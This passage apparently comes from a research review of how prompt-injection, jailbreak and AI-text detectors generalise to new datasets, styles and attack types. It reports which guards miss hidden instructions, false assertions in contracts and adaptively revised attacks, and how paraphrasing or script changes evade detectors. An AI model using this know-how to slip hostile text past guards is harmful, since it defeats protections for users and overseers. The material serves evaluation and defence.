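Low retention is still weak evidence that a feature reflects only formatting. Fomin traces six of the shortcuts to Mosscap, by far the larger of the pool's two collections of attempts to extract a password. A feature that responds to requests for a password could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out and still be a good sign of that attack. A classifier can also name a dataset by recognising its kind of attack, so the same objection applies to the dataset-naming test described earlier, which was 89.1% accurate even on the raw activations.

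Deleting the 14 shortcuts barely changed AUROC. A broader test removes information about the dataset wherever it occurs. Fomin found the 16 weighted combinations of activations that best distinguished the datasets and removed them before training. Performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random combinations lowered it by 0.02 points on average. Performance should have improved if the combinations that distinguished the datasets had carried only shortcuts, so some of the information that identifies datasets evidently also helps to identify attacks. The effect of removing these combinations varied by dataset, from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

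This was one of seven remedies that Fomin tried:

| Remedy | Change on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the 16 combinations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Weight each prompt by the inverse square root of its dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Balance attacks and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
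| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

Four of the seven remedies only change how much weight each prompt gets, so they can't supply a kind of text that the training data lacks. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and a better-tuned version of one might work. But the simplest explanation, that a classifier learns some removable quirks and would generalise without them, looks wrong.

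One-sided datasets don't fully explain the gap either. Among mixed datasets, excluding one that is 95% attacks, the average gap was still 12.5 points. One-sided datasets may still contribute to that gap, because a classifier could learn shortcuts from them in training and then fail on a mixed dataset. Fomin doesn't specify whether the training data for this comparison still included them. There is strong evidence that random splits overstate performance on new datasets, but not about why they do. For instance, holding out the merged password datasets removes both a format and an entire type of attack, so this test can't separate their effects.

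### New topics and new generating models

Detectors of AI-written text allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can choose which language models write the positive examples. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on MAGE, a collection of 437,000 human and AI-written texts from ten domains. They trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each domain and using AI-written texts from the same pool of 27 language models throughout. They also trained a detector on all of MAGE and tested it on other benchmarks, where both the domain and the generating models can differ.

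| Test set for MAGE-trained detectors | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, standard test set | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE, held-out domain (average of ten) | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| HC3, answers to questions (average of five domains) | 0.988 | 89.6% |
| IntelLabs, academic peer reviews | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE, mixed domains | 0.787 | 24.2% |
| FAID, academic writing | 0.718 | 3.8% |

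The average for held-out domains combines scores ranging from 86.6% on posts from a Reddit debating forum to 27.4% on news articles. Shen and colleagues describe the shift to a held-out domain as a change of topic alone. However, MAGE's domains come from separate collections, including Yelp reviews and short stories, so genre, length and formatting change too.

Performance can drop much more on another benchmark than on another domain within MAGE, as the result on FAID shows. But the detector did better on HC3 than on MAGE's own test set. HC3 is an early collection with ChatGPT as its only generating model, and one of its domains, answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, also occurs in MAGE, so texts from a different benchmark aren't necessarily unfamiliar.

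The drop also depends on the direction of the move. A detector trained on MAGE had an AUROC of 0.931 on the peer reviews, but one trained on the peer reviews had 0.533 on MAGE, hardly better than guessing. Peer reviews are a single genre, so a detector trained on them has seen little of the variety in MAGE. (The second detector also used a smaller version of RoBERTa.)

FAID makes it possible to separate the effect of a new domain from that of new generating models. Its training texts are student theses and paper abstracts, with AI-written text from four families of language models. One test set keeps these domains and families, and three others change the domain, the families or both. The task is to decide whether a person, a language model or both together wrote a text. Shen and colleagues report these accuracies for their detector:

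| | Familiar generating models | New generating models |
|---|---|---|
| Theses and abstracts | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| Essays from the IELTS English exam | 72.7% | 67.7% |

Accuracy fell by 21.0 points on the new domain, 1.0 point on the new models, and 26.0 points on the two together. The combined drop is 4.0 points more than the sum of the separate drops, so the new models seem to lower accuracy more on unfamiliar essays. This interaction is less certain than the main effect of the domain, because accuracy on the new models alone had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across three training runs.

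FAID also released some labelled exam essays for validation, and further training on these raised accuracy on the essays from 72.7% to 91.5%. In the terms used earlier, the 21.0-point gap consists of a target drop of 18.8 points and a difference in difficulty of 2.2 points. The exam essays are therefore not much harder than academic writing, and the original detector did worse on them mainly because it had not been trained on anything like them.

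FAID tests one new domain, whose writers are language learners sitting an exam, and three new model families after training on four others. These tests are too few to conclude that the domain always matters more than the generating model. A detector trained on the output of one model may depend far more on which model wrote the text.

Pooling more sources for training worked unevenly. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks and tested them on the fourth. With FAID held out, the best pooled detector had an AUROC of 0.828, while a detector trained on MIRAGE alone had 0.920. With MAGE held out, the best pooled detector reached only 0.610.

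### Human text that the detector is sure is AI-written

The detector's errors on MAGE's held-out domains were mostly human texts classified as AI-written. Shen and colleagues pooled 5,000 human and 5,000 AI-written texts from the ten tests. The detector gave 99.4% of them a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these confident decisions were right. It scored 3,019 of the human texts (60.4%) at 0.95 or higher, and these false alarms account for nearly all the confident errors.

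A detector with an average AUROC of 0.934 can behave like this because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If human texts score 0.96 and AI-written ones 0.999, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every human text. Shen and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate to expose this failure. But they set the threshold for that rate separately on each test domain, so this metric also depends only on order. It shows that the ranking is poor among the highest scores. The false-positive rate at a frozen threshold would show the false alarms much more directly.

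A few labelled texts from the new domain helped somewhat. Shen and colleagues first trained the detector on many small adaptation exercises, so that it would adjust quickly to a new domain, then gave it ten human and ten AI-written examples from the held-out domain. The average detection rate rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, although it fell on three of the ten domains. Combining the original and adapted detectors raised it to 69.0%, still well below the 80.1% on the standard test set. The combined score is

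w · original score + (1 − w) · adapted score, where w = 2 · |original score − 0.5|

When the original score is 0.95 or higher, w is at least 0.9, so the adapted detector has little influence. It mainly reorders texts whose original scores are almost equal, which still matters because so many human and AI-written texts have scores close to 1.

The improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked this formula as the best of several on the same held-out domains. Their results show a fall on one of the ten domains, from 66.2% to 63.6%, although they state that the formula helped on all ten. The labelled examples may also have contributed less than the preparatory training, because adaptation on HC3 worked about equally well with 5, 10, 20 or 50 examples of each kind.

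### The same content in another style

A new source can only show that the classifier's error rates differ, whereas a paired slice, made by rewriting texts from an existing test set, can show that the rewriting itself changed the classifier's decisions.

The Kazakh study introduced earlier contains a very clear case. Kazakh is usually written in Cyrillic letters but also has a Latin alphabet. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports that one detector caught none of the AI-written passages after a program had converted them to Latin letters. When another program converted such passages back to Cyrillic before scoring, the same detector caught 99.0%, without any retraining. The alphabet was therefore the entire problem. With a separate collection of Latin-script texts, nobody could have ruled out differences in topic or writers. (The conversion was automatic, and Latin text typed by people may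 be less regular.)

Professional editing provides natural pairs. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions corrected by human editors. One of the three works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the texts. About 105,000 of the pairs date from before 2023, so AI can have had little part in them, and every one that a detector flags counts as a false positive. The table gives results for these older texts:

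| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| A detector trained on MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits make some detectors more likely to flag a text and others less likely. For the MAGE detector, the effect grew with the amount of editing. Its average score fell by 0.03 among the least edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 among the most edited fifth. The style of a text affects these detectors even when its author and content stay the same.

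Park and colleagues had no AI-written texts for comparison. If an edit lowered all of a detector's scores, the detector would produce fewer false positives but miss more AI-written text, and their data would show only the drop in false positives. They also used a cut-off of 0.5 for all 13 detectors. At that setting, four detectors flagged over 99% of the originals, which left almost no room for editing to raise that rate.

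A drop on rewritten text could just mean that the classifier does worse on any unusual text. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested this with filters that block harmful requests to image generators. They used a language model to translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. For each translation, they made a control by adding typing errors to the original prompt until its embedding was about as far from where it started as the translation's was.

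One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the benign originals, 32.4% of the African American English versions and 43.8% of the Chicano English versions. The typing errors changed its false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so general unfamiliarity doesn't explain the increase. The rate hardly changed for Indian English, though, and fell by 7.5 points for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 4.6 points fewer of the harmful prompts when they were in Jamaican English.

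The comparison depends on the accuracy of the translations, which no native speakers checked. The benign Chicano English prompts, which caused the largest increase, were also the least similar to their originals. Their average embedding similarity was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category. However, Kim and colleagues had a second language model translate everything back and found negligible changes in meaning or toxicity, so a large change in content is unlikely.

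They then trained filters of their own. When the training data contained only standard English, the false-positive rate on the other varieties differed from the standard English rate by 11.5 points on average. With equal shares of all six varieties, there was no difference, and a 1% share of the five others was enough to reduce it to 0.1 points. But the accuracy of nearly 100% in the balanced test is suspicious, because all the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the benign ones from another. These filters may have learned to recognise the collection, which is the shortcut Fomin warns about.

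Detectors of AI-written text can flag formal native English more often than dialect or non-native English. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) set the thresholds of eight detectors to flag 5% of informal human writing. The four strongest then flagged 71% to 98% of a set of formal essays by native speakers, while dialect and non-native writing had the lowest rates. The authors and topics differed between these sets, so the result is weaker evidence about style than a paired comparison. It suggests that the effect depends on what a detector has learned to associate with AI.

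A change in style can also shift a classifier's scores without much effect on its accuracy. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), rewriting claims in other styles left the accuracy of fact-checking models almost unchanged but shifted their predicted probabilities. Most of the probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the shift rarely moved one across the threshold. The shift would still matter to someone who used the probabilities to decide which claims a person should check.

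### RAID and the limits of automatic rewriting

Matched texts also let researchers vary several factors in one benchmark. For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) started with about 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains, such as news, recipes and film reviews. They gave each document's title to 11 language models and asked for a text of the same kind, using up to four settings for how a model chooses its words. Programs then altered every text in 11 ways, for example by replacing words with synonyms. The benchmark contains over six million texts, with one AI-written counterpart to each human document for every available combination of model, setting and alteration.

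Because the combinations are complete, a reader can compare results that differ in only one factor. A detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output caught 98.7% of GPT-2's book texts but 28.7% of GPT-4's. The generating model mattered much more here than in FAID, where the detector had trained on four model families. RADAR, another detector, caught 99.2% of ChatGPT's book texts but 0.4% of its reviews. A setting that discourages a model from repeating words lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points.

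The next table gives detection rates for altered texts, with thresholds set to flag 5% of human texts:

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2's output | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% | 39.5% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% | 78.0% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 65.1% |
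| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 78.6% |

Some alterations make AI-written text easier to detect. Dugan and colleagues point out that the programs that paraphrased texts and chose synonyms used language models from about the same time as GPT-2, trained on similar data. Their output may therefore resemble the text the GPT-2 detector learned to recognise. Automatic rewriting has this problem in general, because it adds the rewriter's own patterns along with the intended style. A rise in the detection rate is also ambiguous without the false-positive rate on human texts altered in the same way, because the detector may flag anything such a program has rewritten.

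RAID has become much easier for detectors trained on it. Thorat and Caines mention two that caught at least 99% of its AI-written texts while flagging 5% of the human ones. The winner of a contest based on RAID, a small model by current standards, caught 97.7%. According to the organisers' report, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the human test documents came from the same distribution as the training documents, so these scores are in-distribution. Dugan and colleagues, who built RAID, had predicted that developers would specialise in whatever it covered. RAID also covers only the text generators and alterations available when it was released in 2024, and *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a newer detector, calls for regular updates.

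### Source, topic and style on one scale

Drops from different studies are hard to compare because the tasks and metrics differ. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the effects of changing source, topic and style on one task. Their linear classifiers, which use activations as Fomin's do, classify answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect.

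In one study, researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of American exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. They used a language model to rewrite every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's abbreviated notes and casual internet English. They trained the main classifiers on the textbook prose. To test a change of topic, they trained separate classifiers on seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others. To test a change of source, they used questions from two other collections, MMLU-medical and MedMCQA. The average in-distribution AUROC over four language models was 0.775.

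| What changes | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Register | 0.10 |
| Source: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so after the largest drop the classifiers are only slightly better than chance on MedMCQA. Specialty had only a small effect, which casts some doubt on topic as the main reason for the losses on MAGE's held-out domains, where genre and source also changed. This is only a hint, because the tasks are so different.

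Mishra and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drop on MedMCQA. They rewrote 100 of its questions in MedQA's format without changing the answers, and AUROC stayed at 0.56, so the format was not responsible. They also argue that register and specialty can't explain the drop, because their effects add up to less. This argument is weaker, since two changes together can lower performance by more than the sum of their separate effects, as they did in FAID. By elimination, they suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers are written. If those answers are more convincing, some of the drop reflects difficulty rather than a failure to generalise.

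The effect of register is real, but its size is uncertain. When a second language model did the rewriting, AUROC fell by 0.08, close to the original 0.10, so the result doesn't depend on one rewriter. But the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 under other rules for choosing which layer of each language model to read. The largest of these drops exceeds the one on MMLU-medical, so a new source doesn't always reduce AUROC more than a new style. Training on all four registers recovered about 0.06 of the lost AUROC, which suggests that much of the loss came from a lack of variety in the training data.

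They also tested the classifiers on 84 questions that patients posted in an online forum. AUROC was 0.70 and 0.68 with the two larger language models, similar to the results on the artificial patient language, and 0.61 and 0.54 with the two smaller ones. The forum differs from MedQA in its source as well as its style, so the low scores can't be attributed to the way patients write.

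## What does a drop on a new attack type show?

The invented detector's largest gap, 40 points, is on slice C, which contains a type of attack absent from its training data. Part of such a gap may come from disagreement about whether texts of the new type count as attacks. People who attack language models also look for whatever the filter misses, whereas film reviewers don't change their style to fool a sentiment classifier. A type of attack that is rare today can therefore become common as soon as attackers find that it works.

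### Attacks outside the detector's definition

When a company uses a language model to review a contract, the other side may have added text to influence the review. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work for a contract-review company, tested eleven small guards on such text in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. A guard is a classifier that screens text before a language model acts on it. Nine of their attacks tell an automated reviewer what to conclude or leave out, which is the kind of text these guards are meant to catch. Three others give no instruction and only assert that a question is already settled or outside the review. None of the guards detected these assertions, but two general-purpose language models detected some of them when given a written test of what counts as manipulation.

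The guard's maker can fairly say that missing such an assertion isn't a failure, because the assertion may be true and the guard looks for instructions. But the contract-review company still needs to catch false assertions, and training the guard on more instructions probably wouldn't help.

A language model can be given a new definition of an attack in its prompt. When Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a detector with a general instruction, it caught 11.0% of attacks hidden in outside data, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Naming that kind of attack in the instruction raised the detection rate to 23.5% and lowered the false-positive rate to 0.5%. Adding three examples raised them to 46.0% and 3.5%.

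The guards in the contract study also did badly on attacks within their definition. Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences that combine six purposes, five harmful and one harmless, with different wordings. The best guard flagged the harmful sentences 27.9 points more often than the harmless ones, compared with 97.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8. For the other ten guards, the difference was between −4.3 and 13.6 points, so they were reacting mostly to wording.

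One guard flagged 29 of 280 harmful sentences, and 28 of those had the same purpose. Its detection rate fell sharply on new attacks that another language model wrote without seeing the originals. A guard tested on only one wording per attack type could therefore seem to detect the type when it detects only that wording.

### Three detectors at a frozen threshold

Biswas tested a detector from the company Protect AI and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each had a frozen threshold that flagged about 1% of benign prompts in one public dataset. Biswas counts five "shifts", but one is the dataset used to set the threshold and another contains only benign prompts. The table gives the share of attacks missed in the other three and in the threshold dataset:

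| Test set | Attacks | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks (threshold dataset) | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Instructions hidden in documents, harmful content | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions hidden in documents, no harmful content | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The detectors' miss rates range from 1% to 97%, but they are already above 50% on the dataset used to set the threshold. The detection rate is 41 to 75 points higher on jailbreaks than on that dataset, so the performance gap is negative. Biswas explains that jailbreaks are close to the detectors' training data. For a ready-made detector, then, the dataset used to set the threshold may be further from the training data than the supposedly new attacks.

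The miss rates for hidden instructions are also misleadingly low, because the false-positive rate rose. The Protect AI detector flagged 39.7% of the benign documents but only 30.7% of the documents with hidden instructions and no harmful content. Its AUROC was 0.424, worse than guessing. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the benign documents, the Protect AI detector missed 99.3% of these attacks and the larger Prompt Guard missed 96.0%.

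A general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, missed 80.5% of the same attacks at its own frozen threshold. But its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more attacks, whereas the other detectors need different training.

The size of the drop was hard to predict from how unfamiliar the attacks looked. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish each new set of attacks from the attacks in the threshold dataset. It did so almost perfectly for all three sets, including the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well.

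Biswas also had to decide what counts as an attack. The hidden instructions come from BIPIA, which includes ordinary requests such as asking for a book recommendation. Biswas counted these as missed attacks in an early version of the analysis, but later removed them because a detector is arguably right to pass them. The same objection could apply to the remaining instructions without harmful content, which only change the form of the model's answer.

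To check that the remaining attacks work, Biswas gave the documents to two small language models with no other protection. The models followed 41% and 43% of the hidden instructions. The attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught, so the misses were not harmless. However, all 210 attacks come from one collection and seven categories, so the 95% interval for the 69.3% miss rate, 62% to 77%, understates the uncertainty about hidden instructions in general.

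### Missed attacks with scores near zero

Biswas defines "severity" as the average of one minus the score over all missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and attack type with enough misses to measure. Much of this follows from the thresholds, so it doesn't necessarily mean the detectors were almost certain that the attacks were safe. A missed attack has a score below the threshold t, so severity must be above 1 − t. With a threshold of 0.004, it can't be lower than 0.996.

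Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, between two and thirty times below the threshold. A rule that sends texts with middling scores to a human reviewer would therefore not catch them.

On the hidden instructions with harmful content, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.062 over all texts, the low figure mentioned earlier. Over the attacks alone, its error was 0.907, which is one minus the attacks' average score of 0.093.

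Benign documents dilute the pooled error. Attacks make up only 7% of the texts, so missing every attack would add just 0.072 to it. With ten times as many benign documents, missing every attack would add only 0.008, even though the detector's performance on attacks would be the same.

The 0.907, though, measures how low the attacks score, which doesn't show poor calibration in the usual sense. Suppose a detector gave all 838 texts a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks. It would be perfectly calibrated, with a pooled error of zero, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. Biswas is right that a low pooled error isn't enough to certify a security filter, since this useless detector would have one. The practical importance of the error on attacks alone depends on the threshold. At the frozen threshold of 0.004, Prompt Guard caught 78.3% of these attacks. At the common default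 of 0.5, it could have caught at most 19%, because a larger share would have pushed their average score above 0.093.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Newcombe's interval for this 57-point gap runs from about 49 to 65 points, so sampling noise does not explain it. Young suggests that the guards may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on the test prompts (contamination), but says the study can't prove this.

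The new set also has a larger share of attacks, with 135 attacks and 10 benign prompts, compared with about 800 attacks and 500 benign prompts in the public set. A guard that allows nearly everything will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it recognises attacks equally well in both.

Young doesn't report separate detection rates for the two sets, but the published totals limit what they can be. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% of all 935 attacks, or 204, and was right on 36 of the 145 new prompts. At most ten of those 36 were benign, so it caught between 26 and 36 of the new attacks and between 168 and 178 of the public ones. Its detection rate was therefore 19% to 27% on the new attacks and 21% to 22% on the public ones. The same calculation for other guards gives these ranges:

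| Guard model | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Possible gap in detection rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
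| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The different mix of prompts explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap and hardly any of Qwen3Guard's. Young recommends Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small gap, but it caught only about half of the public attacks, so it had less to lose. (The paper's table of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445. The extra 100 are benign, so they don't affect these ranges.)

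Some of the remaining drop could occur because the new attacks are harder to classify. They give a plausible professional or personal reason for the request, while many of the public attacks are openly harmful. Measuring the target drop would require a guard trained on similar prompts, and Young didn't train one.

Some of the labels are also debatable. The prompts labelled as new attacks include a customer's plea for a refund after the deadline and a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. There is little reason for a guard meant to block dangerous content to block either one, although Young reports close agreement between annotators.

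Contamination is hard to measure even when developers know about it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes another guard, whose training data overlapped with one category of a public test. When its developers excluded the whole category from the score, the detection rate fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. But the guard had caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category, so excluding it would have lowered the average whether the high score came from contamination or from easy attacks.

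### Detection rates by attack category

Fomin compared several detectors on the same categories of attack. The last column shows results for Fomin's own classifier, which uses Llama-3.1-8B's activations and was tested on datasets left out of its training.

| Category | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
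| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| Instructions hidden in outside data | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 66.7% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Llama Guard does best on openly harmful requests, which it was built to detect, and badly on the rest. The comparison favours Fomin's classifier because it flags more benign prompts than the other detectors do. Even Prompt Guard's perfect score on password extraction is weak evidence that it recognises that type of attack, because all the password-extraction prompts share one system prompt and Prompt Guard may be reacting to that system prompt.

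Holding out both datasets of harmful requests at once lowered accuracy sharply, as described earlier. For hidden instructions, holding out the whole category hardly changed accuracy, which was 62.3% with one dataset held out at a time and 61.6% with all three held out together. On one of the three, the malicious emails in LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two were also missing from training.

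The results also vary more within categories than between them. With one dataset held out at a time, the classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the hidden instructions in InjecAgent, but its accuracy was 63.1% on BIPIA, another hidden-instruction dataset, in which 95% of the examples are attacks. Because formatting and other features of each dataset affect the results so much, a developer needs to test on several datasets of an attack type before making a claim about that type.

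One prompt can have features of several attack types, so Shire and Kim sorted attacks into six types by applying rules in a fixed order. Two annotators independently labelled 150 of the prompts and agreed on about 81% of them. Holding out one type therefore probably leaves some similar attacks in the training data under another label.

### New threats in a production system

A guard in production keeps facing new attack types. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor, where two of the paper's authors work, put into production on 30 March 2026. Fifteen new threats had required an update by June, and the paper follows six of them. Three are new ways of disguising a harmful request, and three are kinds of harmful content that the guard's training had not covered.

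The first version's F1 ranged from 77 to 94 on six general safety benchmarks and from 22 to 84 on the six new threats. The company noticed these threats because they got past the guard, so the low scores are unsurprising and don't show how much a typical new threat lowers F1.

What happened after each update is more informative. For each threat, the company generated training data from at least 30 examples and retrained the guard on everything collected so far. The test texts came mostly from live traffic and stayed out of training. The table shows F1 for five of the threats, in the order in which the company added them:

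| New threat | First version | Last version before training on it | First version trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Obfuscated jailbreaks | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training the guard on earlier threats raised its score on a later one by only 3 to 11 points, and training it on the later threat itself added another 11 to 74. The versions trained on the later threat serve as reference classifiers, so this second gain is the target drop. The threats were not especially hard to classify once the guard had seen examples.

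F1 combines missed attacks and false positives into one score, so it doesn't show how the errors differed between threats. The first version caught 42.6% of the harmful gambling requests and flagged 17.8% of the benign texts in that test set. On role-play it caught 97.4% of the jailbreaks but flagged 66.9% of the benign texts, so it was blocking most role-play, harmful or not. A test set containing only role-play jailbreaks would not have revealed these false positives.

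Low scores on the misinformation categories may also reflect different definitions of harm. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B had an F1 of 0.9 out of 100 on the territorial claims. Whether such claims are harmful depends on the operator's rules and the country's laws, and Meta's model follows a different list of harms.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller drop from testing on jailbreaks in the order they appeared. The researchers trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They sampled part of the collection from a website where users voted for jailbreaks, in proportion to the votes each received. Popular old jailbreaks therefore kept reappearing, which keeps the average miss rate low even if the detector misses many new ones.

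Retraining the detector every week on its own decisions, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But this works only if the detector already catches some of the new attacks. Piet and colleagues warn that the method fails when an attack is completely new.

### Opponents who adapt

All these test sets contain attacks that somebody had already collected, and even a large collection may cover only part of what is possible. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that results on one prompt-injection benchmark don't establish coverage of other attacks. Developers can also train for a fixed benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests language models, notes that a developer can train a system to refuse any prompt with the features of a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. A classifier can likewise learn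 to flag those features whatever the request, and testing it on benign prompts in the same format would reveal this.

A detection rate also describes a single attempt, while an attacker can try again. If a detector catches a share d of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k gets through is

1 − dᵏ

At the invented detector's in-distribution detection rate of 95%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. At slice C's rate of 55%, three attempts give an 83% chance. Real attempts by one person tend to resemble each other, which lowers these chances, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than independent guessing.

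Attackers who receive feedback have succeeded in tests. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested language models acting as web agents. Attacks that a program revised after each failure succeeded 79% of the time on average.

Fixed slices can't measure how well a detector resists attackers who adapt to it. Shire and Kim state that their attacker gets no feedback and never changes a prompt in response to the detector, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't write jailbreaks to evade their detector. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap on held-out datasets may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. Testing for that requires people or programs that try to defeat the finished detector. Their success rate is meaningful only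 if we know how many attempts they had and whether they could see the detector's scores.

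## Does a better in-distribution score mean a better score elsewhere?

A developer choosing between detectors usually knows their in-distribution scores and often little else. If the detector with the best in-distribution score also did best on new text, the developer could choose by that score alone. Research on image classifiers around 2020 suggested that this pattern often holds for images, but the evidence for text is more mixed.

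### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They tested each model on images from the same source as its training data and on images from elsewhere. They then plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical.

A model with no gap would lie on the diagonal. The points fell below it, but for many pairs of test sets they lay close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) and a newly collected imitation of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Old and new kinds of model fell near the same line. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line.

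The line is straight only after rescaling. An accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies would eventually predict impossible values. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. A rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, becomes as large a step as a rise from 50% to 61%. The line is then

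Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the slice) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

### Effective robustness and the raw gap

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) had already used such a line to compare models. It defines a model's "effective robustness" as the model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. On the plot, this is the model's height above the line.

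This can differ from the gap. As an invented example, suppose both test sets are half attacks and half benign prompts, and ordinary detectors lie on a line with a = 0.6 and b = 0. The line then passes through 50% on both sets, which is the score expected from guessing.

| Detector | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the slice (%) | Gap (points) | Accuracy predicted by the line (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
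|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Weak | 60 | 55 | 5 | 56.0 | −1.0 |
| Middling | 80 | 74 | 6 | 69.3 | +4.7 |
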